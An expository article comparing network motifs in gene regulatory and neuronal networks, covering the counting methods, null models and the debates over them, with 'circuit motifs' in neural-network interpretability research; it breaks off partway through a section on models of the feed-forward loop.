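# Circuit motifs in trained neural networks and network motifs in systems biology

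## What a motif is in gene networks and in neural networks

A motif is a small pattern that recurs across a network. In systems biology, which studies how the parts of a cell act together, a motif is a way of wiring up a few genes that occurs more often than chance would produce. In interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, it is an arrangement of learned parts that researchers find repeatedly. Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel introduced the biological usage in 2002, and a team at OpenAI borrowed it in 2020. Both groups hoped that a large network would turn out to be mostly a few repeated patterns, so that someone who understood the patterns would not have to study every part separately.

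### Genes as a graph

A cell makes only some of its proteins at any given time. To make a protein, it first copies the relevant gene from DNA into RNA, a step called transcription. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to the DNA near a gene and either increase its transcription (activation) or reduce it (repression). Transcription factors are also made from genes, which other transcription factors control, so the genes form a network. Biologists draw this network as a graph in which each gene is a node and an arrow runs from the gene for a transcription factor to every gene that the factor controls. Each arrow is marked plus for activation or minus for repression.

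Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues (2002), in *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli*, drew such a graph for a common gut bacterium, with 424 nodes and 577 arrows. Strictly, the nodes were operons, runs of neighbouring genes that the cell copies together. The graph doesn't show how strongly or quickly a factor acts, or what happens when two factors bind at a gene at once.

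Two shapes matter most in this literature. In a feed-forward loop, A acts on C directly and also through B:

A → B, B → C, A → C

In a bi-fan, two sources each act on the same two targets:

A → C, A → D, B → C, B → D

The system that lets *E. coli* feed on the sugar arabinose contains a feed-forward loop. Crp, a transcription factor that controls many operons, regulates AraC, a transcription factor specific to arabinose. Both regulate the operon araBAD, which the cell switches on only when both factors are active.

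A feed-forward loop is coherent if the direct path from A to C has the same sign as the indirect path through B, and incoherent if the signs differ. The sign of a path is the product of the signs of its arrows, with +1 for activation and −1 for repression. A loop with three activating arrows is therefore coherent. If A activates both B and C but B represses C, the loop is incoherent, because A raises C directly and lowers it through B. Three arrows with two possible signs each give eight types of loop, four coherent and four incoherent. In some gene networks the sign of an arrow depends on conditions, and *A meta-analysis of Boolean network models reveals design principles* (2024), which pools 122 published models, puts loops with such arrows in an extra category.

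### Features, weights and circuits

A neural network for recognising images consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a number called a weight. A neuron multiplies the activity of each neuron in the previous layer by the weight of their connection and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the neuron passes it on; otherwise it outputs zero. The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Training sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them slightly, over many examples, to reduce the network's errors.

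In *Zoom In*, an essay in the online journal *Distill*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed terms for describing what a neural network learns in training. A feature is a property of the input that a neuron responds to, such as a curve at a certain angle or the head of a dog. A circuit is a set of features, often fewer than a dozen, together with the weighted connections between them. The group mainly studied InceptionV1, an image classifier. They allowed a feature to be a direction, meaning a weighted combination of several neurons in a layer, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

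An image network and a gene network can both be drawn as nodes joined by positive and negative arrows, but they differ in how informative the presence of an arrow is. In the *E. coli* graph, about 49,000 arrows are possible from the 116 transcription factors to the 424 operons, and only a little over one per cent of them exist, so the presence of an arrow is informative. In an image network, nearly every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so all the information is in the size and sign of the weights.

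The glossary of *Zoom In* allows edges only between features in adjacent layers. This rules out the feed-forward loop, one of the shapes that biologists count, because it needs edges from A to B, from B to C and from A to C, and A and C would be two layers apart. Biologists also count bi-fans, but until someone decides which weights are large enough to matter, any two neurons in one layer form a bi-fan with any two in the next.

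### Two definitions

Alon's definition is statistical. Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002), in *Network motifs*, defined motifs as patterns that occur in a network at numbers significantly higher than in randomised networks. To apply this, they listed every subgraph of three or four nodes and counted how often each occurred. They then built randomised versions of the network, shuffling the arrows while leaving each node with as many incoming and outgoing ones as before. The rule for generating such versions is the null model. A pattern qualified if the probability of a randomised network containing it at least as often was below 0.01. The Z-score gives the size of the excess:

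Z = (observed count − mean randomised count) / standard deviation of the randomised counts

The feed-forward loop passes easily in *E. coli*, with 40 occurrences against an average of about 7.

Milo and colleagues identified motifs by statistical significance, without considering function. They noted that their method would miss patterns that are functionally important but not statistically significant.

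*Zoom In* defines a circuit motif as "a recurring, abstract pattern found in circuits", without requiring a count or a null model. A researcher works out what the features in a circuit respond to, reads the weights between them, and recognises an arrangement seen before. Olah and colleagues named three motifs: equivariance, unioning over cases (the network detects several cases separately, then merges them into one feature that responds to any of them), and superposition (the network spreads a feature over neurons that mainly do something else). Their one-sentence account of the biological idea describes a motif as a recurring pattern in complex graphs, but omits the comparison with chance that Alon's group used to decide what counted as a motif.

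Some biologists have also loosened the term. The review *Network hypermotifs in biological systems* (2026) describes motifs as recurrent and "functionally significant" patterns. Its simplest example is a single factor acting on a single gene with no other regulation. The 2002 method could not have identified this pattern as a motif, because its randomised networks preserve the number of genes with exactly one incoming arrow.

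The bi-fan can pass the statistical test without corresponding to a particular computation. It is strongly over-represented in both *E. coli* and yeast. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, simulated five variants based on examples from yeast, using systems of about 30 differential equations. In one variant, the two targets simply followed the two inputs. In another, where all four arrows activate, a target responded only when both inputs were active, as in a logical AND. Changing only the rule by which the two inputs combine at the target's DNA produced a logical OR, with the same arrows and signs. They concluded that the bi-fan has no characteristic behaviour. These are simulations and not measurements, but a plausible counterexample is enough for a negative conclusion of this kind. Read literally, the *Zoom In* definition might still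 include the bi-fan because it is a recurring pattern, but every example in the essay is a way of computing or storing something, which the bi-fan is not.

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls equivariance a kind of circuit motif, by analogy with systems biology. For example, InceptionV1 has a family of curve detectors, each tuned to a different angle, and rotating the image moves activity from one detector to the next. The paper writes this as f(g·x) = g·f(x), where x is the image, f gives the activity of the family, and g rotates the image on the left-hand side and reorders the detectors on the right. The weights have a matching symmetry, so the weight from feature a to feature b is about the same as the weight from the rotated a to the rotated b.

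But Alon's method has no subgraph to count here. One family has ten members and another is a mirrored pair. They share a set of equalities between weights, which is lost when the connections are redrawn as plain arrows. Someone could design a statistical test for these equalities, say by shuffling the weights and checking how often they still match, but the definition doesn't require one.

### How the idea crossed over

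Before interpretability researchers adopted the word "motif", systems biologists had taken it from sequence analysis, where it means a short run of letters that recurs in DNA or protein sequences. Shen-Orr and colleagues presented their network motifs as a generalisation of this idea. The counting also had precedents, and Milo and colleagues cite related methods for testing hypotheses about social networks. Alon later gathered the results into a textbook, *An Introduction to Systems Biology*, and *Zoom In* cites its 2019 edition.

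*Zoom In* credits Chris Olah with starting the attempt to explain neurons by their weights, in 2018. Gabriel Goh extended the work and found the first of the patterns that the team came to call motifs, the use of negative weights for specialization. The credits give no example, but the equivariance article describes something similar in colour features. An earlier feature for the same hue excites each colour feature, and earlier features for slightly different hues inhibit it, which narrows its response. Nick Cammarata then traced much larger circuits and made the connection to systems biology, having learned about circuit motifs from Nikita Obidin and Nick Barry. So the team had found at least one such pattern before it had a name for the category. It took the name and the ambition from biology but did not use a null model.

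Others were drawing the same comparison at about that time. In *Book Review* (2019), a review of Alon's second edition on the forum LessWrong, the reviewer said they had once seen no reason to expect organisms or deep neural networks to have structure that people could understand, and that the book played a large part in changing their mind. The acknowledgements in *Zoom In* do not mention the review, so it is evidence only that the idea was in circulation.

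### The claim and four requirements

The passage on motifs in *Zoom In* is only a few sentences long and is separate from the essay's three main claims, which concern features, circuits and universality. Olah and colleagues write that in the long run the study of motifs "may be more important than the study of individual circuits", because understanding one motif helps with every graph in which it occurs. They also thought that the study of motifs would first need a solid stock of well-understood circuits.

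The idea of a motif is separate from universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different models. A motif could recur a hundred times inside one network, in circuits that deal with quite different things, and never appear in another network. It is also possible that a curve detector might form in every vision model without being an instance of any wider pattern.

To be useful for understanding networks, a motif must recur, its presence must be informative about function, knowledge of it must transfer to new cases, and it must still be present when the network is described differently. A pattern that met all four requirements would support a generalization broader than a case study but narrower than a law.

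The definition of a network motif requires recurrence, but researchers still have to decide what counts as a separate occurrence. Milo and colleagues listed only patterns that occur at least four times with completely different sets of nodes, so a single gene with many connections cannot produce a motif by itself. In neural networks, a researcher who has just learned to recognize a circuit motif such as unioning over cases will be quick to see it again, and it is hard to know how common the motif is without a record of the places where it might have appeared but did not.

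A circuit motif is named for what it computes, so a researcher who applies the label is already making a claim about function, which may be right or wrong. The label "network motif" makes no such claim, and researchers dispute how much a network motif's shape implies about its function. *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* (2015) covers nearly 17 million simulated three-gene circuits in which each gene is either on or off. Each of the 104 possible wiring patterns could perform at least 12 functions, and 93 of them could perform more than a hundred. "Function" there means the exact pattern of gene activity that a circuit settles into from each starting state. Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, examined the same 104 patterns using a coarser notion of function, based on how complex the dynamics are and what lengths of repeating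 cycle a pattern can produce. They argued that wiring does determine properties at that level. The two results can both stand. It is sensible to require that a motif narrow the range of likely behaviours, and anyone who invokes one should say which behaviours.

Finding motifs would be most useful if studying some instances let a researcher predict something about the next one before taking it apart. Biologists routinely guess what an unfamiliar gene does from its resemblance to a known one, and Shen-Orr and colleagues hoped that resemblance between wiring patterns would help in the same way with newly found gene circuits. Even a pattern that recurs constantly wouldn't help in this way if each instance took as much work to understand as the first.

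The number of motifs also depends on what counts as a node. If Shen-Orr and colleagues had made each gene a node, rather than each operon, the three genes in the araBAD operon would have turned the one arabinose loop into three, with no change in the bacterium. Neural networks allow even more choices of node. Most recent work concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines a circuit there as a sparse subgraph responsible for a given behaviour. The nodes are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and the blocks of neurons that alternate with them. They can also be single neurons, or features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express a model's activity as a few active features at a time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) presents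 neurons and sparse-autoencoder features as alternative bases for describing the same model.

The choice of edges matters just as much. Every component of a transformer adds its output to a shared channel, the residual stream, from which all later components read. Any component can therefore affect any later one, so any three in sequence form a feed-forward loop unless the researcher prunes the graph. A graph drawn according to the *Zoom In* glossary cannot contain this loop. A feed-forward loop is informative about a neural network only if it doesn't result merely from the rule for drawing edges.

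## Counting subgraphs in gene and nerve networks

The arrows in a gene network come from experiments, so an excess of feed-forward loops could reflect the organism rather than how someone drew the graph. But a count is high or low only relative to the count you would expect, and most of the debate about network motifs since 2002 has been over which expectation to use.

### Listing, shuffling and counting again

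In their *Supplementary Web material*, Milo and colleagues describe the counting procedure in enough detail to repeat it. A program stores the network as a grid of 0s and 1s, where each 1 marks an arrow from one node to a node it acts on. Starting from each arrow in turn, the program adds neighbouring nodes until it has a connected group of three or four, then records which arrows run among them. There are 13 possible wiring patterns for three connected nodes and 199 for four. The program corrects for symmetrical patterns, which turn up several times under different labellings of the same nodes.

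The program then shuffles the arrows by repeatedly picking two at random, say A → B and C → D, and swapping their targets to give A → D and C → B, unless one of the new arrows already exists. Each node keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing arrows. If two nodes act on each other, the program swaps that double arrow only with another double arrow, so each node also keeps its number of mutual connections. After many swaps, little else of the original wiring remains. Milo and colleagues made 1,000 shuffled versions of most networks and repeated the count in each.

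Four-node patterns need a stricter comparison. Some of them contain a feed-forward loop, and would look unusually common just because the loop is. The shuffled networks for this test therefore have to contain each of the 13 three-node patterns exactly as often as the real network does. To get there, the program keeps exchanging arrows while tracking the mismatch

E = Σ |V_real − V_shuffled| / (V_real + V_shuffled)

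where V is the number of times a three-node pattern occurs and the sum runs over all 13. It accepts any exchange that lowers E. It also accepts some that raise E, with a probability that shrinks as the run goes on, so that it doesn't get stuck before E reaches zero.

A motif also had to exceed its shuffled average by more than ten per cent, so that a trivial excess in a very common pattern would not count as significant. Milo and colleagues seem not to have applied this rule strictly. They included Little Rock Lake among five food webs that share the motif in which X eats Y and Y eats Z, although this chain occurs there 3,219 times against a shuffled average of 3,120, an excess of three per cent.

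The shuffling method can introduce errors. Shen-Orr and colleagues cut every arrow in two and rejoined the halves at random. King pointed out in 2004 that this doesn't produce all the permitted networks with equal probability. Itzkovitz, Milo and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Comment on 'Subgraphs in random networks'"* that their own simulations of simple graphs had exchanged arrows instead, which samples more evenly. The problem seems harmless for *E. coli*, since Shen-Orr and colleagues tried both methods and got identical results.

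### The feed-forward loop in *E. coli*

Of the 577 arrows in the *E. coli* network, 58 run from an operon to itself. Three-node patterns don't include these arrows, which leaves 519 among 424 nodes.

Suppose someone scattered the 519 arrows with no constraint at all. There are about 424³ ways to choose an A, a B and a C in order, and any particular arrow exists with a probability of about 519/424². A feed-forward loop needs three particular arrows, so the expected number of loops is

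424³ × (519/424²)³ = (519/424)³ ≈ 1.8

The shuffled networks contain more, about 7 with a standard deviation of 3, and for the 40 loops in the bacterium Milo and colleagues give a Z-score of 10. (The rounded figures would give 11.)

The shuffled average is higher because the arrows are so unevenly spread. The average transcription factor controls about five operons, but a few control many more. The node at the top of a feed-forward loop needs two targets, and a node with many targets offers a great many pairs. A factor with 50 targets has 50 × 49 = 2,450 ways to supply a B and a C. Ten factors with five targets each have only 200 ways between them, though they use the same number of arrows. In a large, sparse network with fixed degrees, the expected number of loops is roughly

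⟨K(K − 1)⟩ ⟨RK⟩ ⟨R(R − 1)⟩ / ⟨K⟩³

where K is the number of arrows leaving a node, R is the number arriving, and the angle brackets are averages over all nodes. The three averages in the numerator correspond to A, which needs two outgoing arrows, B, which needs one of each, and C, which needs two incoming arrows. If the arrows fall at random, each of these averages is about ⟨K⟩², and the formula reduces to ⟨K⟩³, which is the 1.8 above.

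The table gives the feed-forward loop counts for four of the networks that Milo and colleagues studied. The "fully random" column shows the result of the first calculation for each network.

| Network | Nodes | Arrows | Fully random | Shuffled | Found | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, genes | 424 | 519 | 1.8 | 7 ± 3 | 40 | 10 |
| Yeast, genes | 685 | 1,052 | 3.6 | 11 ± 4 | 70 | 14 |
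| *C. elegans*, neurons | 252 | 509 | 8.2 | 90 ± 10 | 125 | 3.7 |
| Electronic circuit s15850 | 10,383 | 14,240 | 2.6 | 2 ± 2 | 424 | 285 |

The nematode worm *C. elegans* was the first animal whose nervous system biologists mapped completely. An arrow here means that one neuron makes at least five synapses onto another. The worm has fifteen times as many loops as a fully random network would, but only about 40 per cent more than a shuffled network in which each neuron keeps its number of connections. Most of the excess over a random network therefore comes from how many connections each neuron has rather than how they are arranged.

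Larger networks tend to produce larger Z-scores, even when the loop is no more strongly favoured. The electronic circuit's Z-score of 285 therefore doesn't mean that its designers favoured the loop far more strongly than evolution did in the bacterium. The expected number of loops in a fully random network depends only on the average number of arrows per node, so it stays the same as the network grows, while the number in a real network tends to grow with its size. Milo and colleagues checked this by cutting pieces of various sizes out of the *E. coli* network. The loop's share of all three-node patterns was about the same in small and large pieces, but it fell sharply with size in shuffled versions of the pieces.

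The bi-fan occurs 203 times in *E. coli*, 1,812 times in yeast and 127 times in the worm, with Z-scores of 13, 41 and 5.3. For *E. coli*, Shen-Orr and colleagues expected 57 ± 14 bi-fans from a null model that preserved only the degrees, and Milo and colleagues expected 47 ± 12 from one that also fixed the three-node counts. The real count is far above both, so the choice between these two null models hardly matters.

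### Larger patterns in the bacterium

The 40 feed-forward loops that Shen-Orr and colleagues counted in *E. coli* are not all independent. They counted one loop for each operon at the bottom, and the 40 operons belong to 22 systems with only ten different transcription factors at the top. Most of the excess comes from coherent loops. They found 34 of these, against an expected 4.4 ± 3, but only 6 incoherent loops, against an expected 2.5 ± 2. The probability of getting that many incoherent loops by chance was about 0.03, so the incoherent loop alone would not have qualified as a motif under the 0.01 threshold. They suggested that coherent loops are abundant because of their function, since calculations indicated that such a loop can filter out brief signals.

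They also described two patterns with no fixed number of nodes. In a single-input module, one factor controls a set of operons that no other factor controls, either activating all of them or repressing all of them. For example, ArgR controls five operons for making the amino acid arginine. Shuffling scatters these operons among different regulators, so large modules become rarer. In the real network, 68 operons belonged to modules of more than 13 operons, compared with 28 ± 7 in the shuffled networks.

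The other pattern, the dense overlapping regulon, is a group of factors and a group of operons with unusually many arrows between them. Shen-Orr and colleagues found six by clustering operons that share regulators, and the operons in each had related biological functions. More than 70 per cent of all operons were connected to one of the six. This gives a readable map of the network, but here the researcher must decide where one occurrence ends and the next begins. Their algorithm required more than ten connections and more than two per factor, and they noted that other clustering rules would give slightly different groups.

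A pattern's absence can be misleading too. Apart from factors that regulate themselves, the *E. coli* network had no feedback loops of direct transcriptional control. More than 80 per cent of the shuffled networks had none either, so the absence is weak evidence that evolution avoided such loops. The bacterium does have many feedback loops, but they involve interactions that this graph leaves out.

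### Comparing networks of different sizes

Since Z-scores grow with network size, they are a poor way to compare a bacterium with a microchip. Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004), in *Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks*, got round this by comparing the relative sizes of the Z-scores within each network. For the three-node patterns, they calculated all 13 and scaled them so that their squares add up to one:

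SP_i = Z_i / √(Z_1² + Z_2² + … + Z_13²)

The resulting list is the network's significance profile. A positive entry means that a pattern occurs more often in the network than in its shuffled versions, and a negative entry means that it occurs less often. A large network can have the same profile as a small one.

They found that networks from unrelated fields fell into a few groups with very similar profiles, which they called superfamilies. The transcription networks of microorganisms formed one. Another contained protein signalling networks, the gene networks that control development, and the wiring of neurons. Links between web pages grouped with social networks. Networks that link each word in a text to the word after it had similar profiles in different languages. Power grids grouped with networks of contacts within proteins and with geometric networks, in which the distance between two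 nodes determines whether they connect.

In 2002, Milo and colleagues noted that the gene networks of *E. coli* and yeast shared the feed-forward loop and the bi-fan with the worm's nervous system. They suggested that these networks might face similar design constraints because they all process information. But under the full profile, microbial gene networks and networks of neurons belong to different superfamilies, so two networks can share their most prominent motifs without being very similar overall. The group attributed the microbial profile to the components' slow response, which strongly constrains such networks.

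It also isn't clear that a shared profile indicates a shared function. A power grid and a folded protein do very different things, but in both, nearby parts connect. If closeness alone can produce a characteristic profile, it might also explain the profile of the worm's neurons, which connect mostly to their neighbours.

### Space and growth as rival explanations

Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, objected to both of the group's papers on the grounds that shuffling the worm's connections lets a neuron in the head connect to one in the tail as easily as to its neighbour. A real nervous system could differ from the shuffled network without evolution having favoured any particular pattern.

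Artzy-Randrup and colleagues placed 900 nodes on a 30 by 30 grid and connected them at random, with a probability that fell with distance along a bell curve. No rule favoured any pattern. They then applied the test that Milo and colleagues had used, with 2,000 shuffled networks. The feed-forward loop, the bi-fan and the bi-parallel (one node acts on two others, which both act on a fourth) were all over-represented, with Z-scores above 2, and these were the motifs that the 2002 paper had reported in the worm. The relative significance of all the three-node patterns also resembled the worm's fairly closely, which surprised the researchers, who had not tried to build a realistic model.

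They also grew networks by preferential attachment, in which each new node tends to connect to nodes that already have many connections. The feed-forward loop was over-represented when the arrows always ran from older nodes to newer ones, and under-represented when the arrows pointed in random directions. A biologist who found these networks in nature might have concluded that selection favoured the loop in the first and opposed it in the second, although neither network had undergone any selection.

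Milo and colleagues had reported fewer feed-forward loops than expected in food webs, and inferred that selection acts against an animal eating both another animal and that animal's prey. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues replied that everyone already knew feeding relationships are not random, so an ecologist learns little from rejecting randomness. They also questioned the superfamilies, because a null model that includes distance may suit neurons but not gene regulation, and comparing both with the same kind of shuffled network could make them look alike when they aren't.

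Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Science* with *Response to comment on "Network motifs"* (2004). The group treated the question more fully in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*, a mathematical paper by Itzkovitz and Alon that calculates how many copies of each pattern should arise from distance alone.

Their analysis confirms that connecting nodes to their neighbours produces motifs. Suppose each of N nodes has an average of k outgoing arrows, all going to nodes within a neighbourhood of about M nodes. There are roughly Nk² ways to pick a node and two of its targets. The two targets are close to each other, so the chance of a given arrow between them is about k/M, compared with k/N in a shuffled network. The number of feed-forward loops is therefore on the order of Nk³/M in the spatial network and k³ in the shuffled one, and the excess grows with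 the number of neighbourhoods. The same reasoning applies to any pattern with at least as many arrows as nodes, so all such patterns are motifs in a large enough spatial network.

Itzkovitz and Alon thought this was too many, because most real networks have only some of these patterns as motifs. This suggested to them that something besides distance shapes the networks. They also looked for ratios that distance alone would determine. If three nodes form a triangle and each side points one way or the other at random, two of the eight possible arrangements are feedback loops, in which the arrows run in a circle, and the other six are feed-forward loops. The ratio of feedback to feed-forward loops should therefore be 1 to 3, whatever the number of dimensions and however the probability of a connection falls with distance. In the worm's full network it was about 1 to 22, and among the stronger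 connections there were no feedback loops.

This rules out the simplest spatial model, but a slightly richer one explains much of the difference. Itzkovitz and Alon added a preferred direction, since the worm's sensory neurons are mostly in its head and signals flow from them towards the motor neurons. With a strong enough preference, feedback loops disappear. The revised model matched several pattern ratios in the full network, but it could not account for the many pairs of neurons that connect in both directions, and it did not match the network of stronger connections. Itzkovitz and Alon concluded that function had probably shaped the wiring as well.

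That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The mismatch shows that distance and direction do not fully explain the counts, but the remainder could come from how neurons grow or from rules about which types of cell connect. Itzkovitz and Alon point out that the 1 to 3 ratio assumes a fairly even spread of connections, and that hubs would add feed-forward loops, because the node at the top of each loop has two outgoing arrows. The anatomists who first mapped the worm had wondered whether its many triangles simply resulted from dense local wiring, and the motif counts do not rule this out as a large part of the explanation. Similar doubts apply to mammalian brains. Miner, a neuroscientist, later proposed that a model of cortical wiring in which connections depend on distance could explain some of the non-random patterns observed there.

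The spatial objection is weaker for *E. coli*, and Artzy-Randrup and colleagues agreed that a spatial null model would not suit transcription networks. However, the way gene networks grow could still produce loops without selection for them.

### Signs and cell types in the worm

Another way to improve the comparison is to keep the wiring fixed and randomise a different property. Szilagyi, Gulyas and colleagues (2026) did this with the signs of the worm's connections in *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network*. Every randomised network has the same connections as the real one, so distance and degree cannot explain any difference between them.

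Their map has 297 neurons and 3,638 chemical connections. The group had used the neurotransmitter (signalling chemical) that the first neuron releases and the receptors that the second one has to predict whether each connection is excitatory or inhibitory. This gave 1,555 excitatory and 553 inhibitory connections, with 1,530 unknown. They sorted 64,962 three-neuron subgraphs into 710 types by the directions and signs of their connections.

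They randomised the signs in two ways, keeping the wiring fixed. In the main analysis they shuffled the neurotransmitters among the neurons, left the receptors unchanged, and worked out the signs again. In the alternative they shuffled the signs among the connections, which keeps the overall numbers of excitatory and inhibitory connections but can give a neuron an inhibitory input for which it has no receptor. The first method found 38 over-represented and 9 under-represented patterns, and the second found 147 and 148. Almost every pattern significant under the first method was also significant under the second. But in a companion count, which included patterns embedded in denser ones, two patterns went from over-represented to under-represented when the null model changed.

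The embedded patterns matter because a feed-forward loop may still work as one when its three neurons have other connections. In that count, two kinds of incoherent feed-forward loop were over-represented, with Z-scores of 3.09 and 4.18. Negative feedback was more over-represented, with a Z-score of 5.14. The loop with three excitatory connections was also over-represented, but its count dropped significantly when Szilagyi and colleagues flipped ten per cent of the signs at random to imitate prediction errors. They advise against treating it as a core feature of the worm.

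In *E. coli*, coherent loops made up most of the excess. The worm result is not quite the reverse, because the bacterial comparison shuffled the arrows and the worm comparison shuffled only the signs. A loop could be common in the worm because of its wiring and still have no more excitatory connections than expected.

As some earlier studies had done, Szilagyi and colleagues labelled the worm's neurons by function before counting, dividing them into sensory neurons, motor neurons and the interneurons that connect them, with a separate category for neurons with more than one role. This led to two findings that a count of unlabelled nodes would have missed. First, the two over-represented incoherent loops tended to occur in different places. Many lay entirely among interneurons, but of the rest, one type most often ended at a motor neuron and the other most often began at a sensory neuron.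 Second, they found no instances of the textbook negative feedback loop, in which a sensory neuron excites an interneuron, the interneuron excites a motor neuron, and the motor neuron inhibits the sensory neuron.

### Finding motifs by compression

Using finer labels and larger patterns means running more tests, which produces more false positives. There are about 9,600 wiring patterns with three to five nodes, so testing all of them at the 0.01 threshold would produce about 96 false positives in a network with no motifs. The results are also correlated, because a dense five-node pattern may contain several feed-forward loops, so an excess of one brings an excess of the other.

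Bénichou, Masson and Vestergaard (2023), in *Compression-based inference of network motif sets*, therefore looked for the set of patterns that together allow the shortest complete description of the network, instead of testing patterns one at a time. Any regularity makes a network easier to describe. If the same five-node arrangement occurs two hundred times, one can specify it once and then say where it occurs, without listing all of its arrows each time.

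Their program does this by shrinking each chosen occurrence to a single marked node. The full description then has four parts, and its length in bits is the sum of

- a list of the patterns used and how often each occurs
- the smaller network that is left after the shrinking
- a record of which nodes are marked, and with which pattern
- the details needed to restore the original nodes and their outside connections

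Naming one of the 9,579 patterns takes about 13 bits, so a pattern is worth including only if it saves at least that much elsewhere. Once one pattern has accounted for a group of arrows, those arrows don't count toward the savings from a second pattern. The program compares the result with the shortest description that uses no patterns, only simpler properties such as how many connections each node has and how many of them are mutual.

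The number of bits saved also measures the strength of the evidence. If a given null model generated the network, the probability that another description saves K bits or more is at most 2 to the power of −K. A saving of ten bits would happen less than once in a thousand cases. Bénichou and colleagues caution that this bound can fail if the null model must first be fitted to the network, as models that match each node's connections must be.

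They applied the method to connectomes, complete maps of the connections in all or part of a nervous system. These included *C. elegans* at several stages of development, the whole nervous systems of a marine worm and a sea squirt larva, and various brain regions of larval and adult fruit flies. The hardest case was the adult fly's right mushroom body, a centre for learning, where recording the location of every three- to five-node subgraph took 1.3 terabytes.

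All the connectomes were compressible, and the larger ones were generally more so. Most contained motifs, but several of the smaller ones showed no significant evidence of any. The older method tends to give less cautious results, as Milo and colleagues considered their test effective for networks with only about a hundred edges. The motifs that Bénichou and colleagues found were mostly dense, with many of the possible connections present, and the motif sets had similar overall properties in different animals.

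Their method handles multiple testing well, but it doesn't answer the objection from Artzy-Randrup and colleagues. The simpler descriptions it compares the patterns against account for how many connections each neuron has and how many are mutual, but not for where the neurons are. Neighbouring neurons that connect heavily to each other would form dense subgraphs and make the network compressible, whether or not those subgraphs compute anything. We would therefore expect dense motifs in a fly's brain if repeated circuits were important, but also if neurons tended to connect to their neighbours.

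### From an excess to an explanation

A count also depends on how complete the map is. Milo and colleagues reported finding the same motifs after they added, removed or rearranged 20 per cent of the edges at random, and Shen-Orr and colleagues did a similar check with 25 per cent. The *E. coli* map has since changed by much more than that. *Topological effects of data incompleteness of gene regulatory networks* uses a version from May 2011 with 1,037 operons and 2,574 regulations between them, about five times as many regulations as in 2002. Random changes also imitate missing data poorly, because biologists study some regulators much more closely than others.

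If the map is good, a high Z-score is strong evidence that the network is not a random arrangement of arrows with the given degrees. This is hard to dispute for the feed-forward loop in *E. coli*. But the high score does not show that the loop does something useful, since the bi-fan scores even higher there and has no characteristic behaviour. A low score would not rule out a function either, and the six incoherent loops might each do something essential.

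Shen-Orr and colleagues offered their results as a guide to what experimenters should study, which seems about right. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues proposed getting stronger evidence from the networks themselves. With maps from enough species, researchers could check whether the same function, such as controlling a particular protein, tends to come with the same motif in very different organisms. If it did, that would support selection more strongly than any number of loops in a single bacterium.

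## Mathematical models of motifs and their tests in living cells

Alon's group modelled how quickly each protein accumulates and how a gene responds to two transcription factors at once to find out what a feed-forward loop does for a cell. They then looked for the predicted behaviour in living bacteria.

### How quickly a protein accumulates

Suppose a cell begins to make a protein at a constant rate β, and loses it at a rate α times the amount present. The concentration Y then changes as

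dY/dt = β − αY

and settles where production balances loss, at Y_st = β/α. A cell that starts with none of the protein approaches this level along the curve

Y(t) = Y_st (1 − e^(−αt))

If production later stops, Y falls as Y_st e^(−αt). Whether Y is rising or falling, its distance from its final level halves in each half-life, which is ln 2/α. Only dilution through cell growth and division lowers the concentration of a stable protein, so its half-life is one cell generation.

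The time to get halfway to the final level does not depend on β. A stronger promoter (the stretch of DNA where transcription of a gene starts) makes the protein accumulate faster but raises the final level in the same proportion. Cells can respond faster by continually breaking the protein down, which raises α, but then they have to make more of it to maintain the same level.

### The coherent loop as a delay

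In the commonest coherent loop, A activates B, and both activate C. Let Y now be the concentration of B's protein, and K the concentration at which it starts to act on C. When a signal activates A, A acts on C immediately, but B can't act until Y reaches K. If C needs both A and B, as in an AND gate, it stays off until then. Setting Y(t) = K gives the delay:

T_on = (1/α) ln[1/(1 − K/Y_st)]

If Y has a half-life of 30 minutes and K is half of Y_st, the delay is 30 minutes. A 20-minute signal raises Y to only 37 per cent of its steady level, which is below K, so C never turns on. When a longer signal ends, A stops acting on C, and production of C's protein stops immediately.

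With an OR gate, A can turn C on by itself, so there is no delay at the start. The delay comes at the end of the signal instead, because B keeps C on until Y has fallen to K:

T_off = (1/α) ln(Y_st/K)

The table shows both delays for a half-life of 30 minutes.

| K/Y_st | AND gate, delay in switching on | OR gate, delay in switching off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 min | 100 min |
| 0.25 | 12 min | 60 min |
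| 0.5 | 30 min | 30 min |
| 0.9 | 100 min | 5 min |

The AND loop's response to a signal can depend on earlier signals, because B's protein takes time to disappear. If K is half of Y_st, two 20-minute signals separated by a ten-minute gap can turn C on, though neither would alone. Y is still at 29 per cent of Y_st when the second signal begins, and it reaches K about 15 minutes later, before that signal ends.

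These formulas treat B as having no effect below K and its full effect above it. A textbook chapter, *Analysis of feedforward loops*, simulates the loop with smooth response curves instead. Shallow curves shorten the delay but do not eliminate it. The chapter also varies the ratio between the amount of A that C needs and the amount that B needs. Changing this ratio a thousandfold changes the delay only about threefold, so the delay does not depend on fine tuning of A.

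The arabinose system of *E. coli* is a loop of this kind with an AND gate, where A is Crp, B is AraC and C is araBAD. Crp becomes active when it binds cAMP, a small molecule that the cell makes when it is short of glucose. In *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003) suddenly raised or lowered the cAMP supply and used a fluorescent protein to follow the activity of araBAD. For comparison, they did the same with the lac system, the genes for feeding on lactose, which Crp activates directly. They disabled this system's own repressor with a chemical.

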